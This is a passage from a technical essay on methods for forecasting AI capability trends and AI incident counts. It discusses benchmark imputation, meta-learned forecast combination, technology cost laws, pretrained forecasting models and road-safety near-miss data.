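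Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 newly released AI models, using only data from before each release plus five of the new model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 percentage points, which is quite accurate, since they note that a different test set-up alone can change a score by more than 5 points. Because the method needs those five scores, it can fill a gap in an existing model's record but cannot forecast the scores of an unbuilt one.

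METR's time horizons have many gaps of this kind. In February 2026, an analyst tried to estimate the horizons of GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 before METR published them. The analyst added four benchmarks to the Epoch Capabilities Index, recalculated it, and fitted a line from the index to the logarithm of METR's horizons for eight AI models from 2025. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was far above the 7.9 hours the analyst's followers expected, mostly because the model scored high on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

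Shortly afterwards, Google published a long list of scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding this one AI model made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, look harder. It also moved GPT-5.3 Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, and the analyst wrote that the results had changed substantially. Results are likely to be this unstable when only a few AI models have scores on both a new benchmark and the others in the index.

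The analyst also suspected that companies publish their AI models' best scores. If so, the missing scores would be lower on average than the published ones, and a method that fills gaps from published scores would overestimate ability. The analyst therefore lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8.7 hours in the first version. METR's estimate of 12 hours is too uncertain to show whether the adjustment was a mistake.

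### When the next AI model is stronger

The best test of these methods is whether they work on AI models stronger than any in the data. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods this way on 19 benchmarks. Each method estimated a target model's score on the whole benchmark from at most 50 of that model's answers and the complete results of a group of source models.

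The methods worked well when Zhang and colleagues divided the AI models into sources and targets at random. For example, a regression on 50 randomly chosen questions had a 37% smaller error than the plain average of the 50 answers. But when the weaker models were the sources and the best models were the targets, most methods did no better than the plain average.

Shrinkage can produce this failure. Suppose the source models average 50% on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a new AI model answers 50 questions. For a typical new model, the plain average of its own results has an error of about 7.1 points. The shrinkage formula puts 82% of the weight on that average and the rest on the source models' 50%, which reduces the error to 6.4 points. If the new model's true score is 90%, however, the shrinkage estimate is 83% on average, and its typical error is 8.1 points, compared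 with 4.2 for the plain average. Forecasts of the frontier usually depend on exceptional models like this one.

Zhang and colleagues found one method that was more reliable, augmented inverse propensity weighting. It starts from the plain average and uses the source models only to correct for an easy or hard sample of questions:

estimate = average on the sample + (1 − n/N) · (predicted average on the other questions − predicted average on the sample)

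Here n is the number of sampled questions and N is the number in the benchmark. If an AI model gets 60% of 50 questions right, and is predicted from the source models to get 62% of those and 58% of the other 950, the estimate is 56.2%. If the predictions are too low by the same amount on every question, the error cancels out. This method beat the plain average even for AI models stronger than the source models, but the gains were modest and shrank as the gap in strength grew.

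Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, saw the same pattern with a newer method, which tended to overestimate the weakest AI models and underestimate the strongest. They advise against using it on AI models much better than those in the data.

A change in how AI models work can cause larger errors. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the way AI models solve easy tasks can predict how well they do on hard ones. For each half-year, the study used questions that the three strongest earlier AI models had all answered correctly. Another AI system compared pairs of correct solutions, and the study converted these comparisons into an estimate of ability on the harder questions. For 16 AI models from late 2025 and early 2026, the estimate's squared error was about a fifth of a simple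 baseline's.

That baseline is weak because it assumes no progress, giving every new AI model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. Over a longer period, the comparisons failed to beat even this baseline in four of ten tests in mathematics and science. When calibrated on AI models from late 2024, they underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

These failures do not contradict BenchPress's good results on newly released AI models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos always included the latest earlier releases in their training data, and the five known scores already contained evidence of any jump in ability. Zhang and colleagues deliberately put a large gap in ability between the two groups. A forecaster looking several years ahead faces the same kind of gap and does not have even the 50 answers to work from.

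### Learning which method to use

Other series can also help with the choice of forecasting method. Algorithm selection, as the computer scientist John Rice framed it in 1976, has five parts. For forecasting they are:

- a collection of series x;
- features f(x), which are numbers that describe each series, such as its length or the strength of its trend;
- a list of candidate methods m;
- a measure of performance, such as the error L(m, x) of each method on held-back data;
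- a map S from features to methods, learned so that S(f(x)) has the lowest expected error.

A meta-learner is a model that learns this map. Early versions relied on human experts. Li and colleagues cite a 1992 system with 99 rules based on 18 features. More recent versions train on thousands of series.

Talagala, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos (2018) introduced FFORMS (feature-based forecast model selection). They took series from the first and third M competitions, held back the end of each, and recorded which candidate method forecast it best. They then trained a random forest to predict the best method from the features of a series. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data, and it picks the method that most trees predict. For yearly series, FFORMS used 26 features and nine candidate methods. It was about as accurate as several benchmarks and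 common automatic methods. Its main advantage was speed, because the slow training happens before a new series arrives.

Choosing a single winner discards useful information. If two methods have errors of 1.00 and 1.01 on a series, FFORMS treats the first as correct and the second as simply wrong. FFORMA, for feature-based forecast model averaging, learns weights instead. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *FFORMA*, describe a training phase and a forecasting phase, which together take five steps:

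1. Split every series in a large collection into an earlier part and a test period.
2. Compute 42 features from the earlier part.
3. Fit nine forecasting methods to the earlier part and record their errors in the test period.
4. Train a meta-learner to turn the features into nine weights that add up to 1.
5. For a new series, compute its features, obtain the weights, and average the nine forecasts accordingly.

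The features include the strength of the trend, its linearity, autocorrelations (correlations between readings a fixed number of steps apart), and entropy, a measure of how hard the series is to predict. The nine methods range from the persistence forecast to ARIMA and exponential smoothing. The meta-learner is XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time so that each new tree reduces the remaining error. *Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability* (2022) gives the quantity that it minimises:

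loss = Σₙ Σₘ wₘ(fₙ) · Lₘₙ

where fₙ stands for the features of series n, wₘ for the weight on method m, and Lₘₙ for that method's error on the series.

This loss is a weighted average of the methods' separate errors, so it is no lower when those errors would cancel out in the combined forecast. If one method has an expected error of 1.00 and another 1.05, the loss is lowest with all the weight on the first, even if one usually forecasts too high and the other too low. Training with a limited number of trees normally stops before the weights become that extreme, so FFORMA still benefits from averaging.

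FFORMA, a weighted average of nine forecasting methods, came second in the M4 competition. According to *FRANS* (2022), it was about 10% more accurate than selecting a single method, and removing any one of the nine reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022) reports that its error was 14% lower than a simple average of the nine. Part of this advantage may come from giving little weight to the weakest methods.

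In *FFORMPP*, Talagala, Li and Kang (2019) predicted the error of every method at once. The forecaster can then use only the few methods with the lowest predicted errors, which takes less computing than running all of them. On the M4 data, this was about as accurate as other ways of selecting or combining methods. They also point out that few studies have found meta-learning consistently better than simple benchmarks.

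### Features of a dozen readings

A meta-learner can only be as good as the features it receives, and short series give poor estimates of them. The autocorrelation at lag k is

rₖ = Σ (yₜ − ȳ)(yₜ₊ₖ − ȳ) / Σ (yₜ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the series. If the readings are really independent, the standard error of rₖ is roughly 1/√n. With 12 readings that is 0.29, so a 95% range runs from about −0.57 to 0.57.

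Short series also bias the estimated correlation between neighbouring readings downwards. If the true correlation is 0.5, the estimate from 12 readings averages about 0.25, give or take 0.25. For independent readings, the estimate averages −0.08, with about the same spread. The meta-learner would often fail to distinguish a persistent series from pure noise.

Li and colleagues describe the sum of the first ten squared autocorrelations as a useful summary of a series. In a long series where neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step, this sum is 0.33. In 12 independent readings it averages about 0.4, because squaring makes the random errors positive and they add up instead of cancelling out. The independent readings would therefore seem more persistent than the correlated ones. With 12 readings, the tenth autocorrelation is also calculated from only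 two pairs.

Trend strength has a similar problem. It compares the variance of the remainder, after subtracting a smooth trend, with the variance of the whole series:

trend strength = 1 − (variance of the remainder) / (variance of trend and remainder)

A trend with three parameters besides the level explains, on average, 27% of the variance in 12 readings of pure noise, but only 3% of the variance in 100 such readings. But capability series have such strong trends that the share of variance explained is close to 1 for all of them, so it cannot help in choosing between an exponential curve and a superexponential one.

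A series' features also depend on the scale used. A series of twelve time horizons that doubles with every release has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.75 in logarithms and 0.47 in minutes, although the growth is identical. These features are defined for equal time steps, but AI models appear at irregular intervals.

Some features cannot be computed on a very short series. *FRANS* replaces FFORMA's usual features with 16 that a neural network learns, and lists its ability to handle short series as an advantage. Li and colleagues describe another solution, which computes the features from the forecasts instead of the past data. The forecaster runs all the candidate methods and measures the distance between each pair of forecasts. Nine methods give 36 distances, however short the series. When two methods agree closely, using both adds little, so the distances can help set the weights.

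A simpler precaution is to cut the training series to the length of the series being forecast. A meta-learner trained on long series learns to treat an autocorrelation of 0.4 as a real property of the series. If it is trained on series of 12 readings, it can learn that such a value means little. It will then rely mostly on weights that work well for short series in general, which may be close to equal.

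Barak, Nasiri and Rostamzadeh (2019), in *Time series model selection with a meta-learning approach*, trained six meta-learners on daily series from an earlier forecasting competition. The meta-learners generally beat every individual method, and choosing a subset of the features improved them further, even though these series were longer.

### The choice of reference set

The series used to train a meta-learner are its reference set. A short AI series contributes little to its own forecast, so the choice of reference set largely determines the result.

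| Reference set | Advantage | Assumption about AI data |
|---|---|---|
| Business and economic series | Thousands of real examples | Series with similar features respond alike to the same methods, whatever produced them |
| Simulated series | Any number, length or pattern | The simulation includes the process behind AI progress or harm |
| Past technologies | Real growth, plateaus and breakthroughs | AI is at a comparable stage and faces comparable limits |
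| Other AI benchmarks | The same field and the same AI models | Past benchmarks went through changes like those still to come |

Business series rarely grow a thousandfold, and FFORMA's nine methods include neither a logistic curve with a ceiling nor a superexponential curve. A forecaster could add both, but the meta-learner can learn when to use them only if the reference set contains series that saturated or accelerated. Histories of technology contain only a few such series, and people tend to collect data on technologies that succeeded, so a reference set of famous ones would make long periods of growth look too common.

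Simulation can provide as many series as the forecaster wants. A program called GRATIS generates them from mixture autoregressive models, which compute each new value from earlier ones plus noise, using one of several equations chosen at random. GRATIS draws the parameters from wide distributions to make the series diverse, and it can also search for parameters that produce series with specified features.

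Talagala, Li and Kang used GRATIS to add 10,000 simulated series to the real ones from the first and third M competitions. Those competitions had no weekly, daily or hourly series, so for these frequencies the researchers trained on simulated series alone. The comparable accuracy on M4 suggests that simulated series can at least partly replace real ones. However, their simulated yearly series had 19 to 75 readings, so a series made from METR's 14 AI models would be shorter than any of them.

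A meta-learner trained on simulated growth curves reproduces the assumptions used to simulate them. Suppose a forecaster simulates 70 exponential series for every 30 logistic ones, and cuts off the logistic series well below their ceilings. The two kinds then look almost the same, so about the best the meta-learner can do is give the exponential a probability of 70% each time. That 70% is the forecaster's own prior, and simulating more series adds no evidence for it.

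Augmentation, which makes new examples from existing ones, has a similar limit. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, trained a meta-learner to predict when a forecasting model will make an unusually large error. Such errors are rare, so they created extra examples by mixing the features of a series with a large error with those of a similar series. In experiments with 49,794 monthly series, the meta-learner could identify conditions that lead to large errors. Such warnings would be valuable for AI forecasts, but mixing old examples cannot create a type of failure that none of them contains. The series were also long, averaging 117 to 299 months in the three datasets.

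A reference set of AI series would avoid some of these problems. One candidate is Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection of 133 benchmarks, but these average fewer than 20 scores each and are far from independent. If two numbers per AI model explain nearly all the variation, the 133 series contain little more than two separate histories of progress. BenchPress can fill in missing scores because of this redundancy, but a meta-learner would have almost nothing to compare. The OECD's incident data would also provide too few examples, with only 14 themes from which to learn the effects of 42 features.

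The tests of FFORMS, FFORMA and FFORMPP all used competition data, which included no series on AI progress or AI incidents. The results support learning weights when thousands of similar series exist, but they give no direct evidence that a meta-learner would choose well among growth curves for time horizons or count models for deepfakes. Partial pooling is easier to justify for these AI series because it makes only a few assumptions, and a forecaster can vary μ and τ to see how much the forecast depends on them.

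## How well methods from other fields transfer

Economists, hydrologists and traffic engineers have tested forecasting methods on far more data than AI offers. Their findings carry over to an AI series only if four things are similar:

- **Noise.** A method that starts from the last reading works well if readings are accurate and poorly if much of the apparent change is measurement error.
- **Dynamics.** A series that drifts around a level rewards different methods from one that doubles every few months or approaches a ceiling.
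- **Lead time.** A test one day ahead, after 600 days of data, says little about forecasts three years ahead from seven years of data.
- **Measure of error.** Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms can rank the same two curves in opposite orders, as happened with the sigmoid through METR's time horizons.

### Falling costs as a random walk

Records of what technologies cost are probably the closest match to AI capability series. They are short, often only 15 or 20 yearly values, and most show a steady trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the logarithm of a technology's unit cost, such as the price of one transistor, as a random walk with drift:

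yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the log cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock shifts that year's cost and all later ones, unlike an error around a fixed trend line, which has no effect on the next reading. The forecast for τ years ahead is the last log cost plus τ times the average of the last m yearly changes.

Future shocks add up, which contributes τ to the squared error. The forecaster also misjudges the average change, and that mistake grows with every year ahead, which contributes τ²/m. Because K is itself an estimate, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

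(m − 1) / (m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The table gives the square root of this quantity, which is the typical error in units of K.

| Yearly changes used | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

With 5 yearly changes instead of 33, the typical error is about 50% larger one year ahead and more than twice as large 20 years ahead. With 3 or fewer changes, the formula gives no finite answer.

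Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, from beer to DNA sequencing. They used only five yearly changes for each forecast and compared 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. They explain this by correlated shocks, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another one:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θ · vₜ₋₁

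In this version, the shocks v are independent, and a fraction θ of each shock carries over into the next year's change. A θ of 0.63, which gives changes in consecutive years a correlation of 0.45, matched the errors at nearly all lead times. With this value, the rescaled errors of all the technologies followed the predicted distribution. But Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit those same errors, and a weighted average of the technologies' own estimates was only 0.25. They used one value for every technology because no single series was long enough to estimate it reliably.

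The test also benefits from hindsight. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster in the early years of a technology cannot know whether its costs will fall significantly.

The lead times match AI forecasting well. Farmer and Lafond forecast up to 20 years ahead from six years of data, which is more ambitious than forecasting AI three years ahead from seven years of data. The rates of progress differ more. All but five of the 53 costs fell by about 12% a year or less, and the fastest-falling, for DNA sequencing, halved about every ten months. METR's time horizons for AI models since 2023 doubled every 131 days. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in logarithms. If that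 relation held for time horizons, a typical yearly shock would multiply or divide them by more than four. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it is a reason to expect fast progress to be erratic.

Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts improved with a longer history, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window they examined in detail. The trends sometimes broke, but the breaks were too small or too rare to spoil the forecasts. Using all the data is not good advice for time horizons, because the older data have made those forecasts too low.

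Noise is the other weak point. If one AI model scores too high by luck, its gain looks too large and the next model's gain looks too small, which makes neighbouring changes negatively correlated. Farmer and Lafond found positive correlation, but part of it may come from using yearly average costs, and AI models' scores are not yearly averages. The next table shows how much the type of noise matters when forecasting the true value four steps ahead from 11 evenly spaced readings. Forecast errors are multiples of one shock or one measurement error.

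| Source of the noise | Last value plus average change | Straight line through all readings |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting shocks | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Measurement errors | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The random-walk forecast does slightly better if shocks persist and much worse if the noise is measurement error. METR's intervals are wide enough that a forecaster should not treat the latest time horizon as an exact starting point.

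A benchmark score also cannot pass 100%, whereas a unit cost can keep halving. The error formula could apply to the logit of the score, but errors in percentage points would then shrink near the ceiling. With an error of one logit, the actual score would be 27% or 73% for a forecast of 50%, but 87% or 98% for a forecast of 95%. A series of record scores also never falls, so its shocks cannot be symmetric. For benchmarks, a short history still makes distant forecasts much worse than near ones, but the value of θ and the size of the errors would have to be estimated from benchmark data.

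### Rival laws and rival curves

Forecasters of technology have long disagreed about what drives costs down. Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost fall exponentially with time, while Wright's law makes it fall with experience:

Moore: cost = B · e^(−at)

Wright: cost = B · x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, the number of units ever made, and the forecaster estimates B, a and w. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these two laws with four others on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each law to the data before a given year, forecast the later costs, and repeated this for each possible year.

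Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law, which uses only the current year's production, did worse at short lead times, while a law that combines annual and cumulative production did worse at long ones, probably because of its extra parameter. Nordhaus's law, which combines time and cumulative production, fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

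Moore's and Wright's laws forecast about equally well because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes B · e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a = wg. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount, so averaging their forecasts would improve accuracy very little.

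AI forecasters face the same problem when they choose between release date and computing power as the predictor. Suppose an index has risen by 10 points a year while training computing power quadrupled each year. A rise of 10 points per year and a rise of 5 points per doubling of computing power then fit the past equally well. If computing power only doubles next year, the first rule gives a forecast rise of 10 points and the second gives 5. In tests by Pimpale and colleagues, direct forecasts from computing power and from release date had almost the same error. The choice can still matter, most of all when the pace of investment changes.

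Nagy and colleagues also found that errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A forecaster may therefore learn more from checking how predictable similar series have been than from refining the equation. This finding seems more likely to transfer than the ranking of the laws because it does not require production data.

The laws may agree less closely when applied to measures other than unit cost. *Technological knowledge progress* applied the same laws to technological knowledge in 66 developing and emerging economies from 1995 to 2017, with mixed results. Goddard's law implied that these economies' rate of progress would double in a little over five years, but under Wright's law slow learning delayed the doubling by 18 years. These results are fits to past data, not tested forecasts, but they are a reason not to assume that other measures of progress behave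 like unit costs.

Benchmark scores are more like the spread of a new technology through a market than like costs, because scores and adoption both level off. In *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) collected 29 growth models for data on adoption and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. On simulated series, identifying the right class was easier than identifying the best model, and combined forecasts tended to be more accurate than the individual forecasts.

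The logistic and Gompertz curves illustrate why the best model is hard to find. Both are S-shaped, but with a ceiling of 100%, the logistic curve has its inflection at 50%, while the Gompertz curve, p = e^(−b·e^(−rt)), has its inflection at 37%. If a benchmark score rises from 10% to 50% in two years, either curve can fit both points exactly.

| Years from the start | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
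| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 28% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 81% |
| Score reaches 95% | after 4.7 years | after 6.3 years |

On a test of 100 questions, a score near 25% has a typical sampling error of about 4 points, so the score after one year could not distinguish between the curves. *Technological forecasting with nonlinear models* recommends choosing among such curves by a form of cross-validation. With only a few readings before the inflection, cross-validation has little data to use, and averaging the two curves is safer. Meade and Islam's advice to settle for a class of curves suits benchmarks with a known ceiling. For time horizons, even the class is uncertain because the data do not show whether an inflection is coming.

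### Pretrained forecasting models

A pretrained forecasting model is a neural network that its developers train once on many series. It then forecasts a new series without refitting, so the forecaster does not choose an equation. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, describe how Amazon's model of that name turns past readings into a forecast:

1. The program subtracts the mean of the readings, divides by their standard deviation, and applies the function sinh⁻¹, which compresses extreme values much as a logarithm does.
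2. It adds each reading's position in time and a flag for missing values, then cuts the series into patches, which are short runs of consecutive readings.
3. A small network converts every patch into a list of numbers.
4. A transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, updates these lists in alternating layers. Time attention combines the patches of one series. Group attention combines patches from the same period across several series that the user has grouped together.
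5. An output network produces 21 quantiles for each future step, from 1% to 99%, and the program reverses the scaling.

The 90% quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below with a probability of 90%. The network learns quantiles by minimising

loss = q · max(z − ẑ, 0) + (1 − q) · max(ẑ − z, 0)

where z is the outcome, ẑ the forecast and q the desired probability. For q = 0.9, a forecast that is one unit too low costs 0.9 and one that is a unit too high costs 0.1. The expected loss is therefore lowest when 90% of outcomes fall below the forecast.

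Chronos-2's training data include both real and simulated single series. All the examples of related series are simulated, so what the model has learned about how one series affects another depends on the simulations its developers chose.

The forecaster still has to choose a scale. Suppose twelve time horizons double with each release. If the forecaster enters them in minutes, the first six cover only 2% of the scaled range, so the first half of the history looks almost flat. Entering their logarithms raises that share to 44%. Chronos-2 also assumes evenly spaced readings, but AI releases come at irregular intervals.

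Evidence for pretrained models on short series is encouraging, but it comes from the models' developers. On Chronos Benchmark II, a set of 27 tasks that mostly have average histories of fewer than 300 readings, Chronos-2 reduced the error by 26.5% compared with repeating the last season's values. The next best pretrained model reduced it by 23.3%. These histories can still be many times longer than METR's series.

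*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the earlier report, includes a harder test on monthly data, forecasting German prices for 110 product groups three and twelve months ahead from 2021 to 2025. When the model forecast each series separately, it was only about as accurate as automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing. When it forecast related products together, such as all foods, it beat both methods on most series. The gain therefore came from using the other series, as with partial pooling, and not from making better use of a single short history.

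AI data only partly meet the conditions for that gain. The German food price series cover the same long period at regular intervals, while AI benchmarks start and saturate at different times and their scores come from the same few AI models.

Such tests also need a check for leakage, which occurs when a model's training data include test data. In fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, leakage affected 28% of the tasks for the pretrained model Moirai-2.0, 8% for TimesFM-2.5 and none for Chronos-2. The organisers replace the affected results with substitute values. On another benchmark, GIFT-Eval, the training data of Chronos-2 overlap with the earlier part of some series, which is meant for training, but not with the test part. Ansari and colleagues therefore also tested a version of Chronos-2 trained only on simulated data.

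Leakage can also be indirect. Prices surged in many countries in 2022, so a network trained on one country's prices for that year could have an unfair advantage when forecasting another's, even if the two datasets share no series. The simplest protection is to test a pretrained model only on readings published after its release. Forecasters of AI progress can do this, but they will collect only a few such readings a year.

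### Fixed AI models and newer questions

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tests Chronos-2 on AI scores, though not on AI progress. It scores 19 openly available AI models on 12 datasets whose questions have dates, such as patents by year of grant. Each series shows how the score of one unchanged AI model varies as the questions get newer.

At each step, Thomas and colleagues forecast an AI model's score on the next year's or month's questions from its scores on earlier ones. They required at least five years or twelve months of unbroken history. The historical mean, which averages all past scores, represents the usual practice of reporting a single benchmark result. The damped trend is exponential smoothing with an added slope that gradually flattens. The last column covers LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems with results for 28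 AI models. All figures are average absolute errors in percentage points.

| Method | 12 datasets, next year | 12 datasets, next month | LiveCodeBench, next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Damped trend | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
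| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

The historical mean was worst everywhere. Chronos-2 was best on the 12 datasets, but it beat persistence by only 0.06 points on yearly scores and exponential smoothing by only 0.04 points on monthly scores. On LiveCodeBench, persistence was slightly better than Chronos-2. Such small differences are a weak reason to choose the more complicated method.

Sampling noise probably explains why persistence did well on yearly scores but not on monthly ones. The patent dataset has 10,000 patents a year, or about 830 a month, so the sampling error of a score is at most 0.5 points for a year and 1.7 points for a month. Persistence carries all of that error into the forecast, while smoothing averages much of it out. LiveCodeBench has even fewer problems a month, but the scores themselves changed so much that recent results were a better forecast than a longer average.

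The results are not fully independent evidence, because when one month's questions are unusually hard, all 19 AI models do worse and every forecast misses in the same direction. Persistence reduced the monthly error by 20% compared with the historical mean, but by only 3% after Thomas and colleagues removed the part of the error that all the AI models shared. Persistence was also worse than the historical mean at picking which AI model would do best the next month. A method's average error is therefore the wrong measure for choosing between AI models.

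The low errors of persistence in the table do not show how well it would forecast AI progress. In the table's series, the questions change while the AI model stays the same, so scores drift up or down by a few points. GPT-5.6, for example, did better on newer news questions and worse on newer citation tasks. In a capability series, the tasks stay the same and each new AI model is stronger. A persistence forecast made in March 2026 for OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks would have been 23 points too low by October.

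The results transfer to a company that has deployed an AI model and wants to know how well it will handle next year's documents. However, the test only included forecasts one step ahead. Thomas and colleagues found that scores became steadily worse predictors as they aged, so persistence forecasts would have larger errors at longer lead times.

### A thousand near misses a day

Forecasters of AI incidents might hope to borrow methods from road safety, which has much more data. *Proactive Road Safety Intervention in Australia* (Mihăiţă, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) used sensors in more than 700,000 vehicles to count near misses, mostly in and around Sydney. A near miss was any braking, cornering or acceleration above a set force, such as 0.6 times gravity for braking. The sensors recorded about 1,000 a day between April 2020 and December 2021.

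The study compared eight methods with a rolling-origin test that forecast each of the last 35 days one day ahead. LSTM and N-BEATS are neural networks, while LightGBM, random forest and XGBoost each combine many decision trees.

| Method | Average absolute error (events) | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 162 | 20% |
| LSTM | 164 | 21% |
| Exponential smoothing | 168 | 22% |
| Random forest | 179 | 23% |
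| N-BEATS | 181 | 22% |
| LightGBM | 183 | 22% |
| XGBoost | 227 | 28% |
| Prophet | 237 | 28% |

Mihăiţă and colleagues regard ARIMA and LSTM as equally good and think simple methods did well partly because the number of daily totals was limited. They did not include a persistence forecast, so the table does not show how much any method improves on one. It is also unclear whether the errors are for single areas or for all areas together. The study reports them as averages over separate local areas, but an absolute error of 162 events and a percentage error of 20% together imply about 800 events a day, which is close to the total for all areas.

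This ranking may not hold for a few incidents a month, because random variation causes a much larger share of the error when counts are low. At 1,000 events a day, a Poisson count differs from its expected value by an average of 2.5%. Nearly all of ARIMA's 20% error therefore comes from misjudging the expected count, for example after a change in traffic, and a better method could reduce it. At three incidents a month, a forecaster who knew the expected count exactly would still be wrong by an average of 45%.

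Random variation also hides differences between methods. Suppose one method typically misjudges the expected count by 20% and another by 28%, and their mistakes are independent. At 1,000 events a day, the gap in their squared errors would reach twice its standard error within about two days if the mistakes stayed the same size. At three incidents a month, this would take about 36 years, so ranking the two methods on a few years of AI incidents would be mostly luck.

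The measure of error does not transfer either. Percentage error is undefined when the actual count is zero, so Mihăiţă and colleagues replaced every zero with a one. This hardly matters in an area with many incidents, but in the AI Incident Database's sparse series of vehicle incidents, it would raise the average from 0.62 to 1.19 incidents a month.

Lead time and dynamics also differ. Daily traffic has a weekly pattern that a method can learn from about 90 repetitions, and a forecast for tomorrow needs little else. A forecast of next year's AI incidents, which a regulator might need for planning, depends on how use, risk and reporting will change, and a test of one-day forecasts doesn't measure how well a method predicts those changes.

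Counting near misses may be more useful to AI forecasters than the ranking of methods. Crashes are too rare to forecast daily in a single area, and sensors can record near misses without relying on a journalist or an editor. If AI developers automatically logged harmful actions that their safeguards had stopped, the series would have many more events. Forecasters would then have to check that these events rise and fall with actual harm. Mihăiţă and colleagues cite an earlier study of Sydney that found a moderate spatial association between near misses and crashes (0.17, where 0 means no association). It also found 2,681 small areas with many near misses and few recorded crashes.
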